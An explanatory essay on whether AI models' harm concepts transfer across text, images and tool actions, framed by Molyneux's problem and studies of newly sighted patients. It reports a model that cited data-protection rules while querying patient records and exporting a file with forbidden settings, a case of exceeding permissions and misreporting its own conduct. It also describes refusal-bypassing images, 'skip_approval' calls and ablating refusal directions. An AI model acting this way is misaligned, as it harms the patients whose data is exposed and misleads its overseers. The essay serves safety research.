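# Whether a model's concepts are the same across text, images and actions, and why its values depend on it

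## Background on concepts, modalities and value training

A large language model is a program that produces text a piece at a time, and the companies that build these models usually train them to refuse requests that could do harm. Many models now also take in photographs, and many can operate other software, for example to query a database, send a payment or control a browser. Most refusal training has used typed conversations. How far that training carries over to harm involving images or software actions depends partly on whether the model represents that harm with the same concepts it learned to avoid in text.

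Suppose a drug company's model declines to tell a user how to get at the private records of patients in a trial. The company then connects the model to its trial database, and the user asks for everything on those patients. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, describe a model in this position that told the user it had to follow data protection rules but, in the same exchange, queried the clinical data and exported a document with settings it was forbidden to use. Harmful input can also come as an image instead of text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, paired harmful pictures, most of them real photographs, with a typed request to list the steps of the activity shown, so that all of the harm was in the picture.

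Whether a model recognizes something as the same thing in text, images and actions depends on its concepts. A concept here is whatever lets a person or a model group things as the same kind and draw conclusions from that grouping. A modality is a channel for input or output, such as touch or sight in people, and text, images, audio or actions in models.

The Irish scientist and politician William Molyneux raised a similar question in a letter to the philosopher John Locke on 7 July 1688. He imagined a man born blind who can tell a globe from a cube by touch. If the man gained his sight and saw the two objects on a table, could he tell which was which before touching them? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* (Glenney, Ferretti and Degenaar, 2026) reprints the letter, and philosophers have answered the question both ways. Molyneux's man and the model have each learned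 to sort things through one channel, and the question is whether they can do so through another without further learning.

The parallel is loose in one respect, because Molyneux's man had never seen a shape, whereas a model that takes in images has usually processed a great many before anyone shows it a harmful one. The model may lack only the training that connects harmful pictures with refusal.

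### From image to text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. A stack of layers then updates these lists in turn, with each layer revising a token's list using information from the lists for earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

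A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, usually has two more parts at the front. An image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector, which is a much smaller network, converts those lists into the kind that the language model accepts. The converted patches then stand in the same sequence as the words of the question and go through the same layers. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

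$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a$ the answer. $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, $\mathrm{emb}$ the lookup that turns words into lists, and $f$ the language model. The square brackets join the two sets of lists end to end. In their main system the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion.

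Lee and colleagues trained only the projector and left the language model, which had learned from text alone, unchanged. Their system is a pure case of an adapted model, in which developers attach an image encoder to a language model that they or others have already trained. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the more usual two-stage recipe. Developers first train the projector by itself, then train the projector and the language model together on questions about images. In the pure case, the language model keeps whatever it learned about refusing, but a picture may not trigger it. The projector has learned to produce lists of numbers that help with answering questions, and nobody has checked that it maps a harmful picture to the same place as a harmful sentence.

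A natively multimodal model learns from several modalities together instead of having one attached later, but people use the word "native" loosely. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, reserve it for models trained from scratch on all modalities at once, with no ready-made language model or image encoder. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, also accept models that feed the output of separate encoders into a joint network, so they count Qwen3-VL as native. Li, Zhang and colleagues call it adapted.

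Two recent systems fall between these definitions. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes its model as native, but the model was built on a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, then trained on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model whose shared layers received images from the start of training, through a previously trained encoder, though the early stages were still 85 to 90 per cent text. The training history is therefore more informative than the label, because it shows what the shared layers had learned before they received images and how much they could change afterwards.

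### From text to action

Models act on the world mostly through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains how they work. A developer gives the model a description of each tool, with its name, purpose and required inputs. When the model's output contains a call, the developer's software runs it and sends back the result. Anthropic notes that the model receives only the description and the result, never the code that does the work. The same arrangement lets a model run commands on a computer or control a desktop.

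A model writes a tool call token by token, as it does other text, but the call reads very differently from harmful prose. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave models tools for placing trades, sending wire transfers and changing students' grades, and for some of these the violation lies in a single field. A call is forbidden if its approval field is empty or contains the words "skip_approval", but it may be routine if the field has a proper approval number. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that someone can filter or ignore a harmful paragraph, while a forbidden call may do irreversible damage as soon as it runs.

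*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for robots as an image encoder, followed by a language model and then an action decoder. Together they turn an instruction such as "pick up the red block" into movement. Some systems divide each range of movement into bins and give every bin a token, so the robot's commands come out of the same final layer as words. Others attach a separate small network that produces continuous values, such as the speed of the gripper. Because that network is new, earlier training in polite refusal has not changed it.

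### Directions, probes, ablation and steering

Researchers can also look at what happens between input and output. The numbers a model computes at a given layer and position are called its activations, and the pattern of activations an input produces is the model's representation of that input. The Youtu model has 2,048 activations per position at each of its 48 layers, which is too many to read by eye.

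It helps to shrink the list to two numbers. Say that harmful requests produce activations averaging (3, 4) and harmless ones (1, 4). The difference is (2, 0), which lies entirely along the first number, and that line is this toy model's direction for harmfulness. A new request at (2.5, 6) scores 2.5 on it. Gupta and colleagues do the same with real activations, taken at the point where the model is about to respond:

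$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average over many requests and the division only sets the length to one. What such a direction stands for depends on the contrast behind it. Harmful against harmless requests gives one direction; requests the model refused against requests it went along with gives another, and in their five models the two overlapped without coinciding.

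A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they carry a particular piece of information. Lee and colleagues trained one on the output of their projector to separate patches showing an object from patches showing background. Given a random patch of each kind, the probe scored the object patch higher about 96% of the time. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe for harm can also mislead, because it can learn to detect weapons, for example, without detecting whatever makes the model refuse. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their probes on examples chosen by the model's behavior, comparing harmful requests it refused with safe ones it answered.

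Ablation means switching off part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. In the toy model, ablating the harm direction turns (2.5, 6) into (0, 6). If the model then answers a request that it used to refuse, its refusal depended on that direction. Setting numbers to zero can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, which may make it malfunction for reasons unrelated to harm. To avoid this, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity of single units, or neurons, with its average over safe requests. They also ran the search three times, keeping the units they had already found switched off, because other units can take over their function.

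With steering, researchers add activity instead of removing it. If moving a harmless request for a soup recipe from (1, 4) to (3, 4) makes the model refuse, the direction can cause refusal as well as accompany it. Patching, a related method, copies a value from one run into another. If a request scores 2.8 in chat and 1.2 when tools are available, researchers can replace the 1.2 with 2.8 and see whether the unsafe call disappears. Steering too strongly makes the model produce gibberish, so unsafe tool calls can disappear even though the model hasn't refused.

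### Value training, and why most of it is in text

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text. Value training comes afterwards and aims to shape what the model will and will not do. In one method, developers collect requests paired with good responses, such as a request for patients' records followed by a polite refusal, and adjust the model's parameters to make responses like these more probable.

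The other way is by reward. The model writes several answers to one request, each answer is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a person, a second model that predicts people's preferences, or a program that checks the result. When they are based on people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lee and colleagues used rewards to teach mathematics, but the same mechanism can train values. They sampled eight answers to each problem and compared each answer's score with the group's average. If five of eight answers to the request for records decline and score 1, and three comply and score 0, the average is 0.625, so training makes the five refusals more likely and the other three answers less likely.

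Both methods change whatever inside the model led to its words, rather than changing a concept directly. A range of internal changes could produce the intended responses. The model could learn a broad response to the harm itself or a narrow response to how harmful requests tend to look when people type them, and the two can be indistinguishable on the training examples.

The examples used to train models' values have mostly been text. Gupta and colleagues describe safety training and testing as overwhelmingly textual, and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) makes the narrower claim that safety training usually teaches a model to refuse in its written answer. Anthropic writes that when it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use.

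Part of the reason is that chat came first, and Anthropic says that chat data had been enough for earlier models. Another is that good text examples are relatively abundant and varied. The Kimi developers used text-only examples for one stage of training for this reason, even though they wanted that stage to improve visual skills. They hoped for cross-modal transfer, in which learning in one modality improves performance in another. Examples of good conduct with tools are probably even harder to produce, since somebody has to build the tools, or mock versions of them, before a model can use them. Models adapted from a language model also tend to inherit its conduct, because the language model has often already been trained to refuse some requests.

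### Perceiving, classing and acting

If a model receives a photograph of a man assembling a bomb and lists the steps, at least three things could have gone wrong.

The model may not have perceived what was in the picture. The encoder can lose the detail that matters, or the language model can ignore the picture, as the Kimi developers report theirs sometimes did after its text-only stage. Or the model may have perceived the picture well enough but failed to classify it. It could then describe the man, the pipe and the wires accurately, but the picture would not produce the internal state that a typed request for a bomb produces. Or the model may have classified the picture correctly but failed to act on it. The readout, the later part of the model that turns a representation into behavior, may have learned to refuse only when that state arises from typed words.

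Counting refusals doesn't show whether a failure lies in perceiving, classing or readout, and each needs a different repair. Better perception, for example, will not help a model whose readout is at fault. Asking the model to describe the picture is a fair test of perceiving. Classing is harder to test, so researchers use probes and directions to study it. Steering can then test whether the readout responds once the internal state is present. Whether a concept is the same across modalities depends mainly on classing, but the evidence nearly always reflects perceiving and readout as well.

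The user's request arrives as text whether the model replies in words or calls a tool, so the model seldom has trouble perceiving it. The drug company's model cited data protection while it fetched the data, but this may not show that it had classed the request correctly and merely failed to act on it. Cartagena and Teixeira score the refusal on the model's final message, after all its tool calls have ended, and *Before Retrieval Begins* likewise describes models that decline in words after they have issued the call. By then the tool may have returned a file full of patients' names. If the refusal is a response to that file, it is poor evidence that the model had classed the call as harmful when it made it.

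## Philosophers' answers to Molyneux's question

Locke never replied to Molyneux's letter of July 1688. Molyneux sent him a new version of the question on 2 March 1693, after the two men had become friends, and Locke printed it in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* the following year. Most of the later argument concerns this second version, although the first also included the question of whether the man could tell by sight if objects were within his reach.

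In 1688 Molyneux asked whether the man could "know" which object was which and, without stretching out his hand, whether objects 20 or 1,000 feet away were beyond his reach. In 1693 he left out the distances and the word "know", so that the man only had to "distinguish, and tell" one shape from the other. Matthen and Cohen (2024), in *Molyneux's question about perceptual knowledge*, suspect that Molyneux thought it unnecessary to ask about knowledge, since a man who cannot match the shapes doesn't know which is which, but they argue that the new wording changed the question. An object that looks like a sphere may be an egg-shaped solid seen end on, and a sighted person rules this out by looking from another angle. A blind person checks with the hands instead. The newly sighted man might therefore match the look of the globe to its feel straight away and still have to learn how to check a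 shape by eye.

Locke agreed with Molyneux that the answer was no, but he added restrictions of his own. He wrote that the man could not say which was which "at first sight" and "with certainty", so a man who got it right after looking for an hour, or who hesitated and guessed correctly, would not prove him wrong.

### The case for no

Molyneux argued that the man could not tell the globe from the cube by sight. The man knows how each one feels, but he would also have to know how things that feel that way look, for example that the corner that pressed unevenly into his hand will look like a corner. Molyneux held that people learn this only by seeing and touching the same things, which the man has never done.

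Molyneux's argument depends almost entirely on the claim that people learn only from experience how a shape's look is linked to its feel. He assumed that the look of a corner gives no clue, by itself, to its feel. Anyone who thinks a corner looks pointed in much the same sense as it feels pointed will reject that assumption, and the argument with it.

Locke endorsed this reasoning in a passage about how judgment alters what people think they see. When someone looks at a globe of gold or alabaster, he wrote, sight gives them the idea of a flat circle with uneven shading. Long habit turns this into a solid ball of a single color, so quickly that nobody notices. The newly sighted man has no such habit, so he sees only a shaded disc. *Molyneux's question and the history of philosophy* (Ferretti and Glenney, 2021) concludes that Molyneux said no because the man lacks a link between sight and touch,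 while Locke said no because the man lacks a skill within sight itself.

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley gave a more radical no in his *New Theory of Vision* of 1709. He held that sight alone gives only light and color, and that shape belongs to touch. On his view, people call both a pattern of color and a felt figure "square" because the two have regularly gone together, much as a word goes with what it stands for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Question*, Berkeley held that a seen line and a felt line could not even be joined into one longer line. He pointed out that the image in the eye is upside down and that two eyes can produce a double image, and he argued that sight alone gives no distance. These observations do not clearly show that sight lacks spatial character altogether, since an upside-down image still keeps the parts of a square in order.

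Berkeley's argument against Locke is harder to answer. If a felt square and a seen square were of the same sort, the man would recognize the seen one as soon as he saw it. Locke denied that the man could do this with a cube and a globe, yet he believed that shape was common to both senses. Berkeley concluded that Locke had to give up one of these claims. Berkeley himself agreed that the man would not recognize the shapes, and he rejected the common idea of shape. Most of those who thought the man would recognize them kept the common idea.

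### What Locke could have meant

Locke's negative answer seems to conflict with his own views. Earlier in the *Essay* he listed shape, along with extension, motion and rest, among the ideas that people get by both seeing and feeling. He also held that ideas of such qualities exactly resemble the qualities themselves. If the felt and seen ideas of a cube both exactly resemble the cube, they ought to resemble each other, and the newly sighted man ought to notice. *Locke's Answer to Molyneux's Thought Experiment* (Bruno and Mandelbaum, 2010) sets out this difficulty and compares several ways to resolve it.

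On Laura Berchielli's reading, the man sees solid shapes but does not realize that his new ideas and his old ones are of the same shapes, just as someone can think about the morning star and the evening star without realizing that both are Venus. At first neither he nor the objects are moving, and he needs time and movement to get a clear idea of their form. But the explanation Locke endorsed is that the man lacks a link between sight and touch, and that can't be the problem if looking around for a while is enough.

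Martha Brandt Bolton takes Locke to mean that people never see shape directly and always judge it from color and shading. This removes the contradiction, but it is hard to reconcile with his statement that sight presents a flat circle, which is already a shape. Bruno and Mandelbaum add that judgments are made out of ideas, so a person would need inborn ideas of shape before seeing a shape, which Locke rejected. This objection looks weak, because touch could have supplied the ideas.

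Bruno and Mandelbaum propose that, in Locke's view, sight and touch share ideas of flat shapes but not of solid ones. We can feel a solid shape directly, since a hand can close around it, but we see only a flat appearance and have to learn to judge the solid shape from it. On this reading, Locke would have said yes if Molyneux had asked about a circle and a square, a variant that Denis Diderot proposed in 1749. Locke would also have said yes about a sighted person who gained the sense of touch.

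Matthen and Cohen read Locke the other way. Locke thought that people form the general idea of a cube by taking a particular experience and removing whatever is irrelevant, such as temperature and size. If every experience belongs to a single sense, so does what remains. The man would have one idea of a cube from touch and later acquire another from sight. Both would happen to fit the geometer's definition, but he should be unable to recognize either a square or a cube when he first sees it. Matthen and Cohen doubt the step from experiences to general ideas, because an experience from one sense could contain elements, such as number, that do not belong to that sense alone.

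Bruno and Mandelbaum's reading better explains why Locke put the question straight after his example of the shaded globe. But Locke may not have had a fully consistent position. In the Love & Philosophy podcast episode *Molyneux's Enduring Question with Janet Levin and Brian Glenney*, Glenney suggests that Locke probably said no because he wanted to agree with his friend.

### Counting corners

The German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz answered yes, on two conditions. Someone must tell the man that the two things in front of him are the cube and the globe, so that he only has to work out which is which. He must also have time to get used to seeing, because the strangeness would dazzle and confuse him at first. Leibniz thought that people form the same ideas from the images of sight and touch, even though the images differ, because the content of those ideas is geometrical.

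A cube has eight corners, which are points that stand out. A globe has none, and it looks and feels the same however anyone turns it. These are facts about the objects, so either sense should reveal them. The man remembers that the cube had points that stood out and the globe did not. He now sees one object with such points and one without, and he has heard that one of them is the cube, so it must be the one with the points.

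The man only needs to see that the cube has some corners and the sphere has none, so it doesn't matter that a solid cube shows seven of its eight corners from most angles and four when seen square-on. But uniform things must look uniform to him. The philosopher James Van Cleve raised the possibility that restored sight could be so distorted that corners looked smooth and smooth sides looked cornered. The same reasoning would then lead the man to the wrong object. Van Cleve therefore proposed asking him about the appearances instead of the objects that cause them.

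Berkeley had considered a version of this argument for flat shapes, which held that a felt square is more like a seen square than like a seen circle, because both squares have four angles and four sides. He conceded that the seen square is better suited to represent the felt one, because it has a separate part to mark each part of the felt square. But he argued that having the same number of parts does not make those parts the same kind of thing. Similarly, four place cards represent four dinner guests better than one card does, even though the cards are not like the guests.

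Janet Levin (2008), in *Molyneux's Question and the Individuation of Perceptual Concepts*, draws a point about testing from Berkeley's reply. A closed figure with four corners and four equal sides could be a square or a figure whose sides curve inward. A man who counted corners and assumed that his examiners would use simple shapes would call both figures squares. His success with a real square would show that he could recognize corners, count them and reason from the count, but not that he had recognized a square.

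Hints make a correct answer weaker evidence that a newly sighted man already had the visual concept. In *What Was Molyneux's Question a Question About?* (2021), Cohen and Matthen imagine telling a blind man that red is a dark, warm color and green a bright, cool one. On gaining his sight, he might correctly pick out which of an apple and a leaf was red. He would have worked it out from the description, and it would be odd to say that he had possessed the visual concept of red all along. Molyneux's man, told that one object is the cube and the other the globe, has a puzzle of the same kind, with only two possible answers.

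So to show that the man is using a concept he already had, the examiners have to stop him from working out the answer afresh. Levin suggests telling him nothing about which shapes he will see. She would test him on a square against the near-square, or directly on lines and curves, which give him little to count. She also expects the ability to extend to other simple figures, such as ovals and triangles.

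Her example of hot coals shows why that last condition matters. Suppose the man has learned to tell hot coals from cold ones by touch, and on first seeing them he calls the glowing one hot. He may just have an inborn association between glowing and heat. Levin would credit him with a single concept of heat, covering both senses, only if he could also tell by sight which of two heated coals was hotter.

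### Reid's geometer and Evans's space around the body

In 1764, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave different answers for different shapes and people. He agreed with Locke that everything would at first look flat, like a painting without perspective. The man would therefore recognize a circle or a square immediately, but not a globe or a cube, because solids look different from how they feel. A blind mathematician who gained sight could still work out which solid was which, because the differences follow geometrical rules and he could calculate the flat appearance of each one. He would give the right answer about the cube without recognizing it, and Levin's tests are meant to exclude this kind of success.

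In a paper published in 1985, after his death, the British philosopher Gareth Evans discussed a way to answer yes without supposing that the man has to calculate anything. It begins from the claim that to perceive a shape is to perceive where its parts are. The perceiver locates them in relation to their own body and what it can do, as being to the right or left, higher or lower. When someone traces a wire square in the dark, their finger moves from one corner right to the next, then down, left, and back up to where it began. When the same person sees a square, its corners lie in the same directions, and pointing to each in turn takes the same movements. If people have only one such scheme of places and both senses feed into it, a man who has learned what a square is by touch needs nothing more to recognize one by sight.

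This argument is better than counting corners because it distinguishes the square from the near-square, whose edges pass through different places. But it assumes that people see things as being in places from the beginning. Berkeley denied this, and held that people learn where seen things are by reaching for them. Evans could reply that a man who doesn't yet see things as being anywhere is not yet seeing in the relevant sense. He wrote that the question was not about "how soon after the operation" the man would be able to see.

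In 1996, John Campbell gave another argument for answering yes. He argued that an experience of shape gets its character from the shape itself, so a cube must be experienced in the same way through sight and touch. Levin objects that if the man failed the test, Campbell would have to conclude, as Berkeley did, that we perceive different properties through the two senses. Yet it seems possible for a creature to perceive the same property through both senses without being able to use what it learned through one to recognize that property through the other.

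### One concept, or two with a link

Evans thought that the man's success would not settle whether he had one concept of a square or two. The man might have separate concepts of a felt square and a seen square, with an inborn connection between them. He would then pass any test of recognition. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defended a similar view in 2002, holding that sight and touch represent shape in separate codes and that inborn rules may translate one into the other.

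Levin replies that the extra requirement has no clear content for simple concepts that consist only in a disposition to sort things as "another one of those". If the man sorts seen squares with felt ones, and the test has excluded inference and learned association, she sees nothing more that sharing a concept could require. He might still have doubts because of haze, or because the surgeon warned him that straight lines will look bent. But a person who has always been able to see could have the same doubts, so they do not show that his concept of a square is confined to touch. Levin suggests that Prinz's two codes may be two ways of implementing one concept.

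If a concept is whatever lets someone sort things and draw conclusions from the sorting, Levin seems right about Molyneux's man. But if the man has two linked codes rather than one, something could change one and leave the other as it was. That hardly matters for the test itself, but someone who went on teaching him by touch might find that the lessons didn't change what he did by sight.

Cermeño-Aínsa (2026), in *Perceptual reference, object files and Molyneux's Question*, argues that the answer is yes, and that this doesn't require sight and touch to share a single code. He distinguishes a representation's content from its format. "That is a cube", for example, has the same content in spoken English and in Morse code. He proposes that the mind keeps a file on each object it perceives, and that some of the information from touch is stored there in a form that belongs to no particular sense,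 which could make it available to sight. The proposal shows that the answer can be yes even if seeing and feeling differ greatly. But it assumes that a newly sighted man could open the right file by sight, which is close to what Molyneux was asking.

### What "at first sight" should mean

Berkeley required the man to identify the shapes "as soon as he saw them". Levin thinks Berkeley confused two kinds of immediacy. An identification is immediate in time if it comes in the first moments of sight. It is "epistemically" immediate if the man simply recognizes the shape, without inferring, guessing or relying on an association. Speed is at best a sign of epistemic immediacy, because a quick-witted man could work out a shape by counting corners in a second, while a man who was recognizing a square might need several minutes to look it over. Examiners who choose shapes that rule out inference therefore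 do not need to time the man.

Glenney, in the conversation with Love & Philosophy, calls Locke's condition that the man answer "at first sight" a trick that more or less guarantees a no. Matthen and Cohen explain why by separating two causes of delay. The man may need time to learn to focus, direct his attention and pick objects out from their background, none of which involves touch. Or he may see well but not know which felt shape matches the one he sees. Only the second counts toward a no, and the difference has complicated every report on real patients since the surgeon William Cheselden published the first in 1728.

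Giving the man more time may spoil the test in another way. Glenney suspects that sight becomes usable only with help from touch, as people reach for what they see and find out where it is. If Glenney is right, no experiment can wait until an adult sees well enough for a fair test and still test him before he has started learning the link between sight and touch. Levin asks whether touch is really necessary, and the two leave the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes much the same paradox and suggests newborn infants and animals as better subjects.

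### Many questions, or none worth answering

Ferretti and Glenney tabulated 50 of the best-known answers and found 25 yeses and 25 noes. The two sides do not always contradict each other. Some of the yeses apply only to flat shapes or to trained geometers, and some of the noes rest on the damage that long blindness does to the brain, which Molyneux was not asking about. Levin (2018) observes in *Molyneux's Question and the Amodality of Experience* that it is sometimes hard to tell which question a writer is investigating.

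Pluralists conclude that Molyneux's question is really many questions. In *Many Molyneux Questions* (2020), Matthen and Cohen describe a family of questions about how the senses combine information about space and time. These concern position, shape, change or the order of events, and their answers may differ. Matthen and Cohen deny that the questions all reduce to whether the senses share one representation of space, as an argument like Evans's would require. Bence Nanay thinks the answer varies from person to person, depending partly on whether the person could still form visual images while blind. Gabriele Ferretti separates recognizing a cube from reaching out and grasping it properly, since someone might be able to do one but not the other.

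Fulkerson (2024) goes further in *Many Molyneux answers*, arguing that even a perfectly precise version of the question would settle nothing fundamental by itself. To interpret the result, people must first decide where one sense stops and another begins, what a representation is, and what a psychological explanation should look like. Reasonable people disagree about these things. Berkeley, for example, counted the feeling of moving one's eyes as a kind of touch, so for him a man who runs his eyes along the edge of a cube is not using sight alone. Even if the man scored perfectly, Prinz would conclude that he has two concepts and Levin that he has one.

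Fulkerson is right that the test cannot decide between large theories of the mind, which many of Locke's contemporaries wanted it to do. His objection has less force when examiners use the test only to find out whether a person who learned to sort shapes through one sense can sort them through another, with specified shapes, hints and amount of practice. They can establish that fact without first agreeing on what a representation is.

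## Shape matching by patients who gained sight

In 1728 William Cheselden reported on a boy of 13 who gained his sight after Cheselden pushed his clouded lenses out of the way. At first the boy could not judge distance at all and thought that "all objects whatever touched his eyes", much as things he felt touched his skin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berkeley took this as support for his negative answer, since he had predicted that newly seen things would seem to be in the eye. Voltaire, Diderot and Reid, among others, thought the case was ambiguous because the boy might have needed time to recover from the operation, practice at touching what he saw, or some geometry.

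It is also unclear how much the boy had seen before. The title of Cheselden's report leaves open whether he was born blind or lost his sight too early to remember it. *On Cataract, Artificial Pupil, and Strabismus*, an old medical review, says philosophers "have been grossly deceived" about such patients, because a cataract never removes sight entirely. According to the review, most people with cataracts could make out the size, shape and color of a hand-sized object that stood out from its surroundings. If the boy had already seen the outline of a ball, his case would be a poor test of Molyneux's question.

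Later surgeons reported conflicting cases. In 1841 Dr. Franz showed a globe and a cube to a teenage boy several days after an operation, and the boy called them a disc and a four-sided figure. In 1903 Dr. Ramsay reported on a man of 30 who could tell a ball from a brick the day after he first saw, while moving his fingers as though feeling the objects. These patients had seen different amounts before surgery and recovered to different degrees, so nobody could tell whether touch had anything to do with why the results differed.

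### The 2011 experiment

Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published a much better controlled test in 2011. They found their patients through Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India and studies how they learn to see. In richer countries, surgeons usually remove cataracts in infancy, so very few people there gain sight when they are old enough to follow the test's instructions.

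Four of the five patients were boys, aged 8, 12, 14 and 17, born with dense cataracts in both eyes. The fifth was a 16-year-old girl born with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could all tell light from dark, and two could also tell where a bright light was coming from, but none could make out shapes. The boys received artificial lenses and the girl a corneal transplant. Afterwards, three of them could resolve details as small as 0.24 degrees across at close range, and the other two could resolve details of 0.36 and 0.54 degrees. Standard vision resolves about 0.017 degrees, so their sight was still roughly 14 to 32 times coarser.

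To get around this, the researchers used large objects. They made up 20 pairs of solid forms from a children's building set, each about 3 to 10 centimeters across, and showed them on a plain white background. In each trial the patient examined one object and then chose the matching one from two. In the touch-to-touch condition the patient felt all the objects, which checked that they understood the task and could tell the shapes apart by hand. In the sight-to-sight condition they saw all the objects, which was meant to check that their new vision was good enough. In the touch-to-sight condition they felt the first object and then had to pick it out by eye.

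The researchers tested each patient within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye. Average accuracy was 98% from touch to touch, 92% from sight to sight and 58% from touch to sight. Guessing would give 50%, and none of the five patients did reliably better than that from touch to sight.

That is a large drop, but it does not quite rule out a weak ability to match. If all five patients saw all 20 pairs, 58% is 58 correct answers out of 100, and five people who only guessed would score at least that high in about one out of 15 repeats of the test. In a test this short, a patient whose true success rate was 60 or 65% could easily have scored about the same as someone guessing.

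The researchers were able to retest three of the patients, using new objects of the same sort. The patients had gone about their lives without any training in between. Schwenkler, in *Do things look the way they feel?* (2013), gives their average on the second touch-to-sight test as nearly 80%. One returned after five days, another after a week and the third after almost five months, so the often-quoted figure of five days applies to only one of them.

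Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question was probably no. They thought the patients had improved by learning to match flat features that both senses can detect, such as corners, edges and curves. They doubted that the patients had learned to see solid shape so quickly, because other Prakash patients had needed months to learn to pick objects out of a scene.

### Did the patients see the shapes?

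Schwenkler, a philosopher, argues that the sight-to-sight condition was too easy to show that the patients could see shape properly. They saw each object from the same side both times, so they could have matched the two views by their shadows and rough outlines. Those cues don't help with comparing a seen object to a felt one, which requires seeing the object's shape.

He supports this with another Prakash study, in which Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues showed shaded pictures of cubes and pyramids to three patients between two weeks and three months after surgery. The patients reported several objects in each picture, one for every face. In photographs of everyday things, they pointed to each patch of color or brightness as though it were a separate object. If patients still saw this way after weeks of practice, Held's patients probably saw no better after two days.

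Research on people with normal sight strengthens the objection. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* discusses an experiment by Lacey and colleagues. Participants studied four objects built from blocks, by sight alone or touch alone, and then had to identify which of the four they were given again. Rotating the object made them do worse when they used the same sense both times, but made no difference when they switched senses. Matching across the senses therefore seems to rely on a representation of shape that stays the same from different angles, whereas matching within a sense can rely partly on a particular view. A better control would have been to show the patients an object from one side and ask them to pick it out from another. Tests of AI models need similar care, because a model can tell two pictures apart without recognizing what is in them.

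Held and colleagues considered whether the patients improved because they had become better at seeing solid shape, but rejected the idea because this ability develops so slowly. Schwenkler replies that this slowness makes the original failure uninformative. Both points may be correct. But if the patients still could not see solid shape at the second test, they must have reached 80% by using corners and edges. They could presumably see some corners and edges on the second day too, since they scored 92% when matching one seen object to another, yet they couldn't use them to find the object they had felt. Schwenkler's objection explains why the patients lacked the best method of matching, but does less to explain why they didn't use the cruder one until later.

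### Flat shapes and moving objects

In a 2011 blog post, *Has Molyneux's Question Been Answered?*, Schwenkler suggested using a circle and a square instead of solid objects. Later work on what patients can see supports his suggestion. *The Limits of Shape Recognition following Late Emergence from Blindness* (McKyton, Ben-Zion and colleagues, 2015) reports on 11 people in Ethiopia who were born with cataracts or developed them very early, and had them removed only years later. The patients looked at arrays of 4 to 12 items and had to find the odd one out. They could do this when it differed in color, size or flat shape, but generally not when they had to infer its shape from shading, from an implied outline, or from the visible part of a partly hidden figure. Their ability to infer shape in these ways recovered little within a year of surgery.

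Flat shapes may, however, be hard to recognize by touch. They are usually presented to blind people as raised lines on paper, as the philosopher Kevin Connolly proposed. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, points out that most blind children find even simple raised-line shapes hard to identify, because they have handled solid things all their lives and have seldom encountered drawings. Some do not assume that a shape's outline has to be continuous. Cheng does not see this as a reason to give up, since patients could practice before surgery. A thick cut-out square might also avoid much of the difficulty, because a child could handle it as an object.

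Schwenkler also suggested letting the objects or the patients move. Held's patients could shift their position but had to stay seated, and they never saw an object turn, although they could run their hands all around it. Schwenkler cites M.M., a man who regained his sight after about 40 years of blindness. Five months after surgery, M.M. called a still drawing of a cube "a square with lines", but he saw a cube at once when the drawing appeared to rotate. However, M.M. had been able to see until he was three, so he may have relied on something he learned as an infant. Connolly doubts that people blind from birth could use such cues straight after surgery, and Cheng adds that movement is only one of at least 13 cues to depth.

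*Learning to perceive shape from temporal integration following late emergence from blindness* (Orlov, Raveh and colleagues, 2021) gives each side some support. Orlov and colleagues tested 23 Ethiopian patients, months to years after surgery, with shapes that passed behind a narrow slit. The patients judged the direction of movement as accurately as sighted children who saw blurred versions of the pictures, but recognizing the shape was harder. When the slit was narrower than about 27% of the shape's length, viewers had to put the slivers together in memory. Of 11 patients who took the test repeatedly, 5 could do this at first and 10 could by their last session, compared with 35 of 36 sighted participants. In a test with 48 shapes, each shown only once, 7 of 21 patients succeeded, and 6 of those 7 had practiced on the earlier task. So two days after surgery, a patient might see clearly that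 an object is turning but still be unable to combine the views into one shape.

Test objects that are easier to see are also easier to match by reasoning. Clarke (2016), in *Investigating what felt shapes look like*, notes that even with the building blocks, a patient could have felt many edges and then picked the object that looked busier. With a square and a circle, counting corners would be enough. He quotes M.M., who said after two years of sight that he had become better at guessing what he saw but was "still guessing". Clarke therefore thinks that the patients' failure on Held's test did not settle Molyneux's question, and that success would not have settled it either. He suggests measuring how quickly patients respond, because recognition is usually faster than inference. Levin's square and near-square would also help.

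### Testing early or late

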